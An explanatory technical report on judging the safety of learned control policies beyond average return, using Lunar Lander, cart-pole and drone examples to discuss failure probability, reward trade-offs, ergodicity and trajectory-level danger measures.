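# Assessing the safety of learned control policies beyond expected return

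## Policies, trajectories and return

A control policy is a rule that chooses a machine's next action from its sensor readings. It might determine when a spacecraft fires its engine or how far a car turns its wheels. People can write such rules by hand, but this is hard for a machine with many sensors, so engineers often train a neural network instead. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways to train a policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward, a number that marks behaviour as good or bad. Imitation learning adjusts it to behave more like an expert who has demonstrated the task.

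Researchers usually judge a learned policy by its average score. Someone deciding whether the policy may fly also needs to know how often it will crash and how close it comes to crashing the rest of the time. Both the average score and these safety measures are estimated from the record of what happened in each run.

### From single actions to an average score

The state sₜ is the machine's situation at time step t, including its position, its motion and anything else that affects what happens next. The action aₜ is what the policy chooses in that state. π usually denotes the policy, and if the policy acts partly at random, π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The controller often has access to only part of the state, called its observation. For example, a lander may measure its own position but not the ground below.

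A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one run of the policy:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a landing, a crash or a time limit. Many papers call it a rollout.

After each action the simulator gives a reward rₜ, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In one of Santana's examples, a policy that earns 1 point per step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at γ = 0.9. Where no discount is mentioned, "return" means the plain sum, with γ = 1.

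One episode is partly luck. Expected return removes the luck by averaging over all the episodes the policy could produce:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

The E stands for that average, which is taken over the policy's random choices, the randomness of the environment and the draw of the starting state. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced a widely used library of test environments, describes the learner's standard goal as maximising the expected total reward per episode, where the environment draws each episode's initial state at random.

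Santana gives an example with only three possible trajectories, whose returns are 5, 10 and −5. One policy produces them in 10%, 30% and 60% of its episodes, so its expected return is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 0.5. Another policy produces them in 20%, 70% and 10% of its episodes, so its expected return is 7.5. In a real task nobody can list all the trajectories, so the tester runs the policy many times and averages the returns.

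### The Lunar Lander task

Lunar Lander is a small simulated landing task that Oleg Klimov created. The Farama Foundation now maintains it as part of Gymnasium, the continuation of OpenAI's library. The current version is LunarLander-v3. The craft starts at the top centre of a two-dimensional view with a random push and must land on a flat pad with rough ground on either side.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the policy receives eight numbers at every step: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and a yes-or-no contact signal for each of the two legs. It can take one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. A variant with continuous throttle also exists. Fuel is unlimited. The terrain changes from episode to episode, but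 the eight numbers don't include its shape. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) points out that this makes safe landing particularly hard, because the policy has its absolute coordinates but not its distance from the ground.

These readings use different scales, which matters when setting a speed limit on them. Multiplying the horizontal velocity by 5 and the vertical velocity by 7.5 converts them to the simulator's units per second, and multiplying the rate of rotation by 2.5 converts it to radians per second.

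An episode ends when the lander's body touches the ground, which counts as a crash, or when the lander drifts off the side of the view. It also ends when the lander comes to rest, on or off the pad. If none of these happens within 1,000 steps, the simulator stops the run.

The reward is built around a running shaping score, which steers learning by giving credit for progress long before touchdown. The exact formula is in *lunar_lander.py*, the source file of the previous version, and the Farama Foundation's version history lists no change to the reward since:

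shaping = −100 × distance from pad − 100 × speed − 100 × |tilt| + 10 × legs on the ground

At each step, the policy receives the change in this score since the previous step. A leg touching down adds 10 points, which are lost if the leg bounces off again. Firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points per step, and firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. Tilt is measured in radians, and a tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) subtracts as many points as one leg contact adds. The speed term uses the unevenly scaled readings, so moving sideways at one unit per second subtracts 20 points, while falling at the same speed subtracts only about 13.

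If the craft comes to rest, a reward of +100 replaces the ordinary reward on the last step. If it crashes or leaves the view, the replacement is −100. A run that reaches the 1,000-step limit gets neither. Older documentation described these amounts as additions to the step's ordinary reward, but the code overwrites that reward.

The shaping reward is the difference between successive scores, so with γ = 1 the shaping rewards over an episode add up to the final score minus the initial score. The lander starts about 1.41 units above the pad, so if it is almost still its shaping score is near −141. At rest in the middle of the pad with both legs down, its score is +20, a gain of about 161 points. Coming to rest adds 100, and the fuel penalty subtracts about 30, the figure a comment in the source file gives for a hand-written controller. The episode therefore returns about 230. The same gentle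 landing half a unit to the side would return about 180.

The commonly quoted score of 200 lies between those two figures. On OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that any user could edit, the task counted as solved once a policy averaged 200 over 100 consecutive episodes. The Farama Foundation's current documentation gives 200 as the task's reward threshold and also calls any single episode that scores at least 200 a solution. The figure has no basis in the physics of landing. Brockman and colleagues wanted such thresholds to measure how quickly an algorithm learns, by counting the episodes it needs to pass one, and they described the choice of threshold as ad hoc.

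The 200-point scale also applies only to undiscounted returns. At γ = 0.99, a reward of +100 at step 300 adds about 5 points to the return, and a crash penalty at the same step subtracts the same amount. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) estimates an expected discounted return of about 14 on LunarLander-v3, based on 20,000 episodes at γ = 0.99. The policy had been sabotaged to fire the left engine with probability 0.2 below a certain altitude, regardless of what it would otherwise have done. The sabotage presumably explains some of the shortfall, but discounting alone would put a competent lander's return well under 200.

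Whatever the discount factor, the return combines several quantities that some researchers prefer to keep separate. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task, has separate rewards for the outcome, shaping, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) computes the rate of successful landings, which is close to the number a safety assessment needs, alongside mean reward and mean fuel use.

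### Failure probability

A safety rule is a yes-or-no test on a whole trajectory. For Lunar Lander a simple one is that the body never touches the ground and the craft never leaves the view. Once the rule is fixed, every episode either keeps it or breaks it, and the failure probability is the chance of breaking it:

p(π) = Pr[τ breaks the safety rule]

This is an average over the same episodes as J(π), but each episode contributes a 0 or a 1 instead of a score. If only the trajectory worth −5 breaks the rule in Santana's example, the two policies have failure probabilities of 60% and 10%, and the policy with the higher return is also safer. If only the trajectory worth 10 breaks it, perhaps because it is a fast route close to an obstacle, the probabilities are 30% and 70%, and the policy with the higher return is less safe, although neither expected return has changed. The next section covers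 how often real rewards behave like this.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state stays inside a permitted region at every step of the episode. They then look for the (1 − δ)-safe policy with the highest expected return.

Much of the earlier work they discuss imposes a weaker constraint, limiting the average amount of unsafe behaviour per episode. Every trajectory may then contain a violation, provided the violations are small enough on average. For example, a drone that spends 1% of each flight outside its permitted airspace has a failure probability of 100%, even though it is inside 99% of the time. A limit on the average can still guarantee a low failure probability, but it has to be much stricter. A failed episode of 1,000 steps may be unsafe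 for only one of them, so to be sure that no more than 1% of episodes fail, the average share of time inside the safe region has to be at least 99.999%.

The rule must also include a time limit. *EigenSafe* (2025) treats the first departure from the safe region as a permanent failure, so the probability of still being safe can only fall or stay level as the run gets longer. A failure probability for ten seconds of flight is therefore little help in estimating the probability for an hour.

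Researchers also define success and failure differently. In *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) count a Lunar Lander run as a failure if the craft crashes or is no longer visible. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) counts an episode as a success if it ends with the lander at rest. A craft still hovering when time runs out is therefore not a failure under the first definition, but it isn't a success under the second. Neither definition limits how hard the legs may hit the ground, as a real landing would require.

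*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes estimating the failure probability as an important step in certifying safety-critical systems.

### The same policy under different conditions

J(π) and p(π) depend on the operating conditions as well as the policy, because both are averages over a distribution of starting states, wind, noise and other disturbances. In LunarLander-v3, the initial push, the terrain and small irregularities in engine thrust vary at random. Wind and turbulence are off by default, but a tester can turn them on, set their strength or change the gravity. Two papers that report results "on Lunar Lander" may therefore have tested policies under different conditions.

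Gross and colleagues show how much the starting push can matter. They took a well-trained, publicly available policy, fixed the terrain, and varied only the horizontal and vertical force on the craft at the start, each between −1,000 and 1,000 in the simulator's units. The source file draws its random push from the same range, so these were ordinary starting conditions. The policy landed safely from most of the pushes, but they found clusters of failures with two of their search methods. Plain random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe after a push downwards and to the right.

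A tester who draws more pushes from that corner will measure a higher failure probability for the same network. The same applies to weather. If a policy fails in 2% of calm episodes and 20% of windy ones, its failure probability is 11% when half the episodes are windy and 3.8% when a tenth are. Either figure can be correct, but it means little without the proportion of windy episodes.

### Safety in training and in use

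Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which can cause crashes when a policy is trained on a physical machine. Much of the research on "safe reinforcement learning" is about preventing these crashes. This report addresses a different problem, which is how to assess a finished policy. Its weights no longer change, so it has a single failure probability for given operating conditions.

Turchetta and colleagues measured safety both during and after training on Lunar Lander. They trained policies under an automatic teacher that moved the craft to a safe state whenever it came too close to danger, then tested the policies without it. Policies trained without a teacher crashed or otherwise failed an average of 1,228.8 times during training, compared with 1.6 times under the best sequence of interventions. Yet the finished policies were similar. Those trained without the teacher had a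 mean return of 236.3 and a failure rate of 7.9% in testing, compared with 233.8 and 10.5% for those trained with it.

The contrast was even sharper under the strictest teacher, which kept the craft within narrow limits throughout training. The policies failed only once on average in training, the fewest of any teacher, but failed in 30% of test episodes. Turchetta and colleagues attributed the poor test result to the narrow limits, which had kept the policies from reaching large parts of the state space during training.

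## How a high average return can hide unsafe behaviour

A policy's expected return can rise while its probability of failure also rises. This can happen when many good episodes outweigh a few crashes, when fuel savings offset the penalty for a harder landing, or when the reward leaves out a hazard. An average over many separate runs can also be a poor predictor of what happens to one machine over its working life.

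### Good episodes outweigh rare crashes

Suppose an engineer has to choose between two policies for Lunar Lander. Policy A scores 260 in 97% of its episodes and crashes in the other 3%, scoring −100. Policy B scores 235 in 99.9% of its episodes and crashes in 0.1%, also scoring −100. Their expected returns are:

J(A) = 0.97 × 260 + 0.03 × (−100) = 249.2

J(B) = 0.999 × 235 + 0.001 × (−100) = 234.7

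Both policies exceed the usual threshold of 200, and A's average return is about 14.5 points higher than B's although A crashes thirty times as often. A scores 360 points less when it crashes than when it lands well, but it scores 25 points more than B on every good landing and has far more good landings than crashes. A could crash in 7% of its episodes and still match B's average return.

A large enough crash penalty would rank B above A. If a crash scores −c, A's expected return is 252.2 − 0.03c and B's is about 234.8 − 0.001c, so B ranks higher once c exceeds about 600. With a crash score of −500, A would still rank higher.

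Rare failures may barely lower the average return, even if the reward measures only safety. In the cart-pole task, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. It earns 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 500, until the pole tilts too far or the cart leaves its track, so it only loses points by failing. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six policies that averaged at least 490 points and tried to prove that each would stay safe for 200 steps. They couldn't prove it for any of them, and for one policy the proof covered only 27 steps.

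Each policy consisted of decision trees, which pick an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pole's angle is above a certain value. This makes it practical to check whole regions of states at once, using a method called reachability analysis:

1. The verifier starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state.
2. It cuts the box along the tree's tests, so that the policy takes the same action everywhere within each piece.
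3. It works out where the physics would move each piece in one step, and draws a new box around the result.
4. It repeats this with the new boxes until one of them overlaps the unsafe region or 200 steps have passed.

If no box ever overlaps the unsafe region, the policy is safe from every permitted start, at least in the modelled physics. An "unsafe" verdict is less reliable because each new box is slightly larger than the set of states the policy can reach. The excess builds up from step to step, so a box can overlap the unsafe region even when no real trajectory enters it. When König and colleagues split the suspect starting states into smaller boxes, the proof got further in 16 of 21 cases.

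A search by simulation also found real failures in two of the six policies, but none in the other four, which may be safe. One of the two failing policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Failures this rare lower the average return by less than 0.0001 points, and a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one.

König and colleagues then retrained other cart-pole policies, starting half the practice episodes from states that led to possible violations. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423, and they still couldn't prove any policy safe for all 200 steps. They point out that practice episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps, so the return may have fallen for reasons other than the gain in safety.

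In a second task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, retraining produced a policy that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. But the proofs covered only success at the task, which the reward already encouraged.

### One part of the reward pays for another

Return is a sum, so reward gained in one place can make up for reward lost in another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles.

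Lunar Lander's reward allows a similar trade. The shaping score penalises speed, but the policy regains those points when the craft slows down, and a craft at rest has zero speed however hard its legs hit the ground. The fuel penalty is permanent, so a policy that brakes with the main engine for 20 fewer steps and lands harder gains 6 points, as long as the craft's body stays off the ground.

Chen and colleagues (2023) found that Lunar Lander policies trained only for return often relied on high speed. These policies averaged more than 200 points, but when the researchers set a speed limit of 0.9 for the whole flight, the policies kept to it in only 84.3% of test episodes. An episode counted as safe whenever the craft stayed under the limit, so some of the unsafe episodes may have ended in gentle landings.

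Chen and colleagues then trained policies with a constraint on the probability of ever breaking the speed limit, aiming for 95% safe episodes. Their better method reached 95.3%, and an earlier method reached 93.3%. Policies trained with a constraint on the average amount of speeding reached only 89.0%. The policies from the better method had almost the same return as the unconstrained ones, so someone comparing only returns would have seen little sign of the difference in safety.

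Safety cost more in two other tasks, where simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards:

| Task and training method | Mean return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, no constraint | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| CarGoal1, probabilistic constraint | 14.62 | 99.06% |
| PointGoal1, no constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% |
| PointGoal1, probabilistic constraint | 6.76 | 94.30% |

In both tasks, someone choosing by return would pick the less safe policy.

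### The reward leaves out a hazard

A policy can enter a dangerous situation without lowering its return if the reward doesn't penalise the danger. For example, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that if a car's reward includes progress but leaves out passenger comfort, the policy may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares learning algorithms on several small tasks in which the safety rule is separate from the reward. In ColourWorld, the policy moves around a grid and earns 1 point for reaching a coloured square, while the safety rule forbids certain squares. Goodall and Belardinelli trained one set of policies with ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that learns how much future reward each action leads to, and another with an added penalty for breaking the rule. Both sets earned the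 full 1.000 points, but the ordinary policies kept the rule in 0% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the penalised ones.

In the Media Streaming task, the less safe policies had the higher return. The policy manages a data buffer that must never run empty. Data leaves the buffer at an average of 0.7 packets per step, and the policy can refill it quickly, at 0.9 packets per step, or slowly, at 0.1. The policy loses 1 point for each step of quick refilling but none for an empty buffer. The ordinary policies almost never refilled quickly. They lost an average of 0.017 points over 40 steps, and the buffer ran empty in every episode. The penalised policies lost about 22 points but kept the buffer from running empty in 97.5% of episodes.

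Return can also track safety closely. In Bridge Crossing V2, where the policy has to cross a slippery grid to a goal without touching lava, ordinary Q-learning earned 0.986 points on average and was safe in 98.6% of episodes. A policy that falls into the lava presumably never collects the point for reaching the goal, so unsafe behaviour lowers the return even though the reward has no term for lava.

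### The average run and the single run

Expected return averages over separate episodes, each with a fresh start. A real machine goes through its episodes one after another, and a bad one can affect every later one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average over many runs equals the average along a single, very long run. It uses a coin game to show how far apart these averages can be.

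A player starts with 100 points and stakes all of them on every toss of a fair coin. Heads increases the total by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The expected total therefore grows by 5% per round:

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

After two rounds, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are below the starting total. One head and one tail together multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds the expected total is about 13,000 points, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a point. A tiny number of lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

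Maximising the expected total means staking everything on every toss, which ruins almost every player. Baumann and colleagues also report testing PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on this game. Its policies were less reckless but still ended with less than they started with. Methods that optimise the long-run growth of a single run learned to win the game, but researchers have so far tested them only in fairly simple environments, including Lunar Lander.

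The other example is closer to a safety problem. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

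The robot's problem is easier to fix than the gambler's. The direct route looks better only because the return covers a single trip. If the return covers a series of trips, and a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total once the series reaches 23 trips. In the coin game, however, a longer series makes the expected total more misleading.

Policies A and B raise the same issue as the robot. A simulator supplies a new lander after every crash, but an operator with only one lander can't continue after the first. That lander has a 50% chance of crashing within about 23 landings under policy A and within about 693 under policy B.

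### Different returns, same safety

A low return doesn't necessarily mean a policy is unsafe. In the original Bridge Crossing task, Goodall and Belardinelli found that one algorithm designed to respect constraints avoided the lava and stayed safe in 98.2% of episodes, but never reached the goal and earned 0 points.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, separated safety from return in a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They prepared a list of controllers under which, by their analysis, a set of safe states was forward-invariant, meaning that a drone that starts inside the set never leaves it. The learned policy only chose which of these controllers to use as the drone flew to a point and hovered there, so in principle even a terrible choice would be safe.

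They tested this by replacing some or all of the policy's choices with random ones, flying 40 simulated episodes each time:

| How the policy chose controllers | Mean return | Mean switches between controllers | Largest pitch angle (radians) | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choices only | −1,873 | 27 | 0.314 | 0 |
| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 0.314 | 0 |
| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 0.320 | 0 |
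| All random | −2,353 | 987 | 0.328 | 0 |

The random choices made flight much less efficient, but the drone never tilted beyond about 19 degrees. The drop of 480 points therefore did not mean that the drone was in danger.

The evidence for safety has limits. A policy that fails in 1% of flights has about a two in three chance of completing 40 flights without a failure, so the safety argument depends heavily on the proof by Tsai and colleagues. That proof establishes a separate safe region for each controller. Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each one is stable by itself, and the proof doesn't fully rule this out.

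### Whether a correct reward would be enough

One objection is that these examples only show what happens when the reward is wrong. If the reward covered every hazard and penalised crashes appropriately, the policy with the higher expected return would be the better policy, and nobody would need a separate measure of safety.

The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences fit it. One of their conditions is continuity. Suppose a car's owner prefers a successful trip to leaving the car parked, and prefers leaving it parked to a crash. Continuity requires that at some probability of crashing, the owner is indifferent between taking the trip and leaving the car parked, so the penalty for a crash must be finite.

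Knox and colleagues used this idea to find the price of a crash in published rewards for self-driving cars. If G is the return of a trip and p is the probability of success, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

A 2021 survey was able to compare the return for driving halfway and crashing with the return for staying parked under nine published rewards, one of which was for a racing video game. Seven gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing. Even the strictest of the nine favoured driving over staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the survey's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. Published rewards could therefore favour driving at crash rates far above any that the public would accept.

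Such lenient penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty for crashing is too large early in training, when the policy still drives badly, the policy may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. A lenient penalty may help training, but that doesn't justify using it to judge the finished policy.

The right penalty is also hard to recognise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, notes that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. In the lander example, a crash score of −100 would put B ahead if A's good landings scored 240 instead of 260. Knox and colleagues propose using money as the unit of reward, which would at least make the price of a crash explicit.

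Some people want a limit on crashes, such as no more than one per 1,000 landings, and the highest return available within it, rather than a fixed penalty for each crash. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate continuity. For example, suppose policies X and Y both crash in exactly 0.1% of landings, X has the higher return, and policy Z crashes in 3%. Someone who insists on the limit prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Now suppose a random draw before each landing chooses between X and Z. However rarely it chooses Z, the overall crash rate is above 0.1%, so the mixture ranks below Y. Continuity requires some mixture of X and Z to be exactly as good as Y, and none is, so no finite crash penalty can reproduce these preferences.

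A fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour can still lead to the same choice as a limit in some tasks. Chen and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed in general, although a larger weight on safety does push the solution towards safer behaviour. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the broader concern that a single reward can't represent goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale. For example, someone may think that no amount of saved fuel can be weighed against a life.

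Much of the objection is right. Anyone who flies accepts some risk of a crash, and it is hard to defend accepting a crash rate of 0.1% but rejecting 0.1001% however high the return. If the operator can state a finite penalty for a crash and the reward includes everything that matters, expected return is the right basis for the operator's choice. For a cheap craft with nobody on board, A may be better than B.

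The return reflects one person's judgement of how much a crash should count against other outcomes, and passengers, manufacturers and regulators may each judge this differently. If a tester reports the crash rate separately, they can all apply their own judgement. A gap in return also doesn't show how serious the worse outcome is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this point about theoretical work on advanced AI, which usually measures performance against the best possible result and so can't distinguish a mediocre outcome from a catastrophe. The paper suggests also comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the system, much as Knox and colleagues compare a trip with leaving the car parked.

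Setting the correct penalty for a crash makes the expected return harder to measure. Suppose the penalty is 1 million points and a crash happens once in 10,000 episodes. Crashes then lower the expected return by 100 points. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of including no crashes, in which case the measured average will be about 100 points too high.

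## Measuring danger along a trajectory

The failure probability records only whether each episode failed, so a drone that clears a wall by a centimetre counts the same as one that stays ten metres away. To tell such runs apart, a tester has to measure how close each run came to its limit and, if it crossed the limit, how far and for how long. The tester then has to combine these measurements across many runs, and the method used can change which policy looks safer.

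### Measures from one run

Suppose a quantity xₜ, such as a drone's speed, should never rise above a limit L. The exceedance at step t is

eₜ = max(0, xₜ − L)

If Δt is the time between steps, a tester can compute six measures from the record of a run:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any violation | 1 if xₜ > L at any step, otherwise 0 |
| Time in violation | Δt × (number of steps with xₜ > L) |
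| Peak exceedance | max eₜ |
| Integral of exceedance | Σ eₜ Δt |
| Time to first failure | earliest time at which xₜ > L |
| Smallest margin | min (L − xₜ) |

For a quantity that should stay above its limit, such as the distance to an obstacle, the signs are reversed. If a run breaks the limit, the smallest margin is the negative of the peak exceedance. If it doesn't, the peak exceedance is zero no matter how close the run came, so only the smallest margin distinguishes a near miss from a flight that stayed well clear of the limit.

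These measures can disagree even in very simple cases. Here are three runs that exceed the same limit by different amounts for different lengths of time, with Δt = 1:

| Run | Peak | Time in violation | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over by 10 for 1 step | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Over by 2 for 5 steps | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Over by 0.5 for 20 steps | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

All three runs break the limit and have the same integral. The run that exceeds the limit by 10 is the most dangerous by peak but the least dangerous by time in violation.

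The right measure depends on how the hazard causes harm. A single moment of excess load can snap a wing, so the peak matters, and so does the smallest margin in runs where the wing held. For a drone outside its permitted airspace, the risk of meeting another aircraft grows with the time spent there, so duration is a reasonable choice. The integral suits harm that accumulates with both the size and the duration of the excess, such as harm from a toxic gas. It assumes that doubling the excess is exactly as bad as doubling the time. If harm grows with the square of the excess, the tester can sum the squares instead, which gives 100, 20 and 5 for the three runs.

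Research benchmarks often report a single "summed cost", which can be either a duration or an integral. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot that breaks a speed limit has a cost of 1 per step however fast it goes, so the sum is a duration. A robot that rises too high has a cost that grows with its height, so the sum is closer to an integral. In both cases, *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its summed cost averages less than 25 over 128 episodes. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a policy could spend three whole episodes above the speed limit and still pass with an average of 23.4, provided it stayed within the limit in the other 125.

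### Time to first failure

Time to first failure is a good measure for a machine that runs until it fails. It is hard to average, because a run that ends safely has no failure time. Suppose a policy fails in one flight out of 1,000, two seconds after take-off. Averaging over only the failed flights gives a mean time to failure of two seconds, which makes a fairly reliable policy look very unreliable.

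*EigenSafe* avoids the problem by tracking the probability that a run is still safe at time t. Under fairly general conditions, this probability eventually shrinks by the same factor at every step:

Pr(safe until t, starting from x) ≈ c × φ(x) × λᵗ

The factor λ describes the policy in its environment, and a value closer to 1 means a safer policy. With λ = 0.9999, for example, the chance of still being safe halves about every 6,900 steps. The function φ(x) compares starting states, and c is a constant.

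The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and otherwise slips or stays put. The chance of survival differs among three starting cells, but in the long run it falls at the same rate for all three.

The formula fits a landing less well than it fits a drone that hovers indefinitely. A lander that has come to rest stays safe, so its chance of being safe levels off instead of shrinking towards zero.

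### Rules about time

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing safety rules that involve deadlines or the order of events. It builds these rules from conditions of the form h(xₜ) ≥ 0 using "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until".

A run's robustness value measures how well it keeps such a rule. *TGPO* (2025) credits the idea to Donzé and Maler (2010). A positive value means that the run keeps the rule and a negative value means that it breaks it. As *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) explains, the size of the value is the distance from the boundary between the two. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the definition piece by piece:

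- A single condition has the value h(xₜ), which is its margin at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over a stretch of time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For example, suppose a drone must always stay at least 1 m from obstacles and must come within 0.5 m of its target at some point in the first 20 seconds. In one flight it never gets closer than 1.3 m to an obstacle, so the "always" part has a value of 1.3 − 1 = 0.3. Its closest approach to the target in that time is 0.7 m, so the "eventually" part has a value of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The two parts are joined by "and", so the whole rule has the smaller value, −0.2, which means the drone broke the rule by 20 cm.

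"Until" combines the two operations, as in the rule "stay below the speed limit until the craft is on the pad". For each moment when the craft might count as being on the pad, the formula in *TGPO* takes the smaller of two numbers: how well the craft meets the pad condition at that moment, and its smallest speed margin up to then. The robustness value is the largest of these results.

For the plain rule "always x ≤ L", the robustness value is the smallest margin from the table above. It therefore has the same weakness as the peak, since one bad step and a thousand equally bad steps give the same value. Rules that mix units are also difficult, because a margin of 0.3 metres can't be compared directly with one of 0.2 metres per second. The tester first has to put them on a common scale, for instance by dividing each margin by its limit.

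### Rules that a single state cannot settle

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses robustness values to evaluate policies but not to reward them during training. An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, whereas a robustness value depends on the smallest and largest margins over a stretch of the run.

Many safety rules depend on history in the same way. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed over a set period. Suppose the limit is an average of 50 km/h over ten seconds, and two cars pass the same point at 58 km/h. The first car drove at 40 km/h for five seconds and then at 58 for five, so its average of 49 was within the limit. The second drove at 45 instead of 40 for the first five seconds, which raised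 its average to 51.5 and broke the rule. Because the cars now have the same position and speed, a test of their current state cannot tell them apart.

Prashant and Easwaran therefore label whole or partial trajectories as safe or unsafe, whereas most of the earlier work they discuss labels states. They use these labels to estimate which states tend to lead to unsafe behaviour.

An engineer can also enlarge the state, for example to include the car's speeds over the last ten seconds, so that a test of the current state can show whether the car has broken the rule. This is useful during a run, when a controller must detect whether it is about to break the rule. A tester who has the full record can apply the rule to it directly.

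### Telling collisions from close flights

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, compared three ways of summarising the danger in a flight. They trained policies in simulation to fly a drone to a target among vertical cylinders. At each step they measured the drone's clearance, the distance from its centre to the nearest obstacle's surface, which is negative inside an obstacle. They converted it into a cost that rises as the drone gets closer to the obstacle. With their settings, the cost is about 0.02 at 1 m, 0.3 at 0.3 m and just under 1 at the surface, and it never exceeds 2.

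They then reduced each flight's costs to one number by taking the sum, the maximum or a smooth version of the maximum called log-mean-exp:

C = (1/κ) log[(1/T) Σ exp(κcₜ)]

Here T is the number of steps. The exponential makes the largest costs dominate the average, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. A small κ gives roughly the mean cost and a large κ roughly the maximum. Tan and colleagues used κ = 20. If a flight of 300 steps has a cost of 1 at one step and 0 at the rest, its mean cost is about 0.003 but its log-mean-exp is about 0.71. The smooth version is useful in training because steps other than the worst one also affect it, so the policy can learn from them too.

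Tan and colleagues compared the three summaries on flights by their own policy and several others, checking whether each flight had hit an obstacle. They evaluated each summary by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen colliding flight has a higher score than a randomly chosen collision-free one. A summary unrelated to collisions has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every colliding flight above every collision-free one has an AUROC of 1.

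| Summary of the flight | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Summed cost | 0.697 |
| Log-mean-exp | 0.998 |
| Maximum cost | 1.000 |

The summed cost ranked about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. The cost formula suggests this happened because a long near miss can add more to the sum than a short collision. A drone that flies 0.3 m from an obstacle for 300 steps accumulates a cost of about 90 without touching anything, while one that cuts through an obstacle for 10 steps adds at most 20 during the collision. The sum also varied considerably with flight length, but log-mean-exp stayed close to the maximum when flights grew from 300 to 600 steps.

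The maximum's perfect score is expected. A collision means the clearance fell below zero, and the cost always rises as the clearance falls, so the maximum cost is the smallest clearance on a different scale. The sum's low score is more informative, although another mix of flights would give a different figure.

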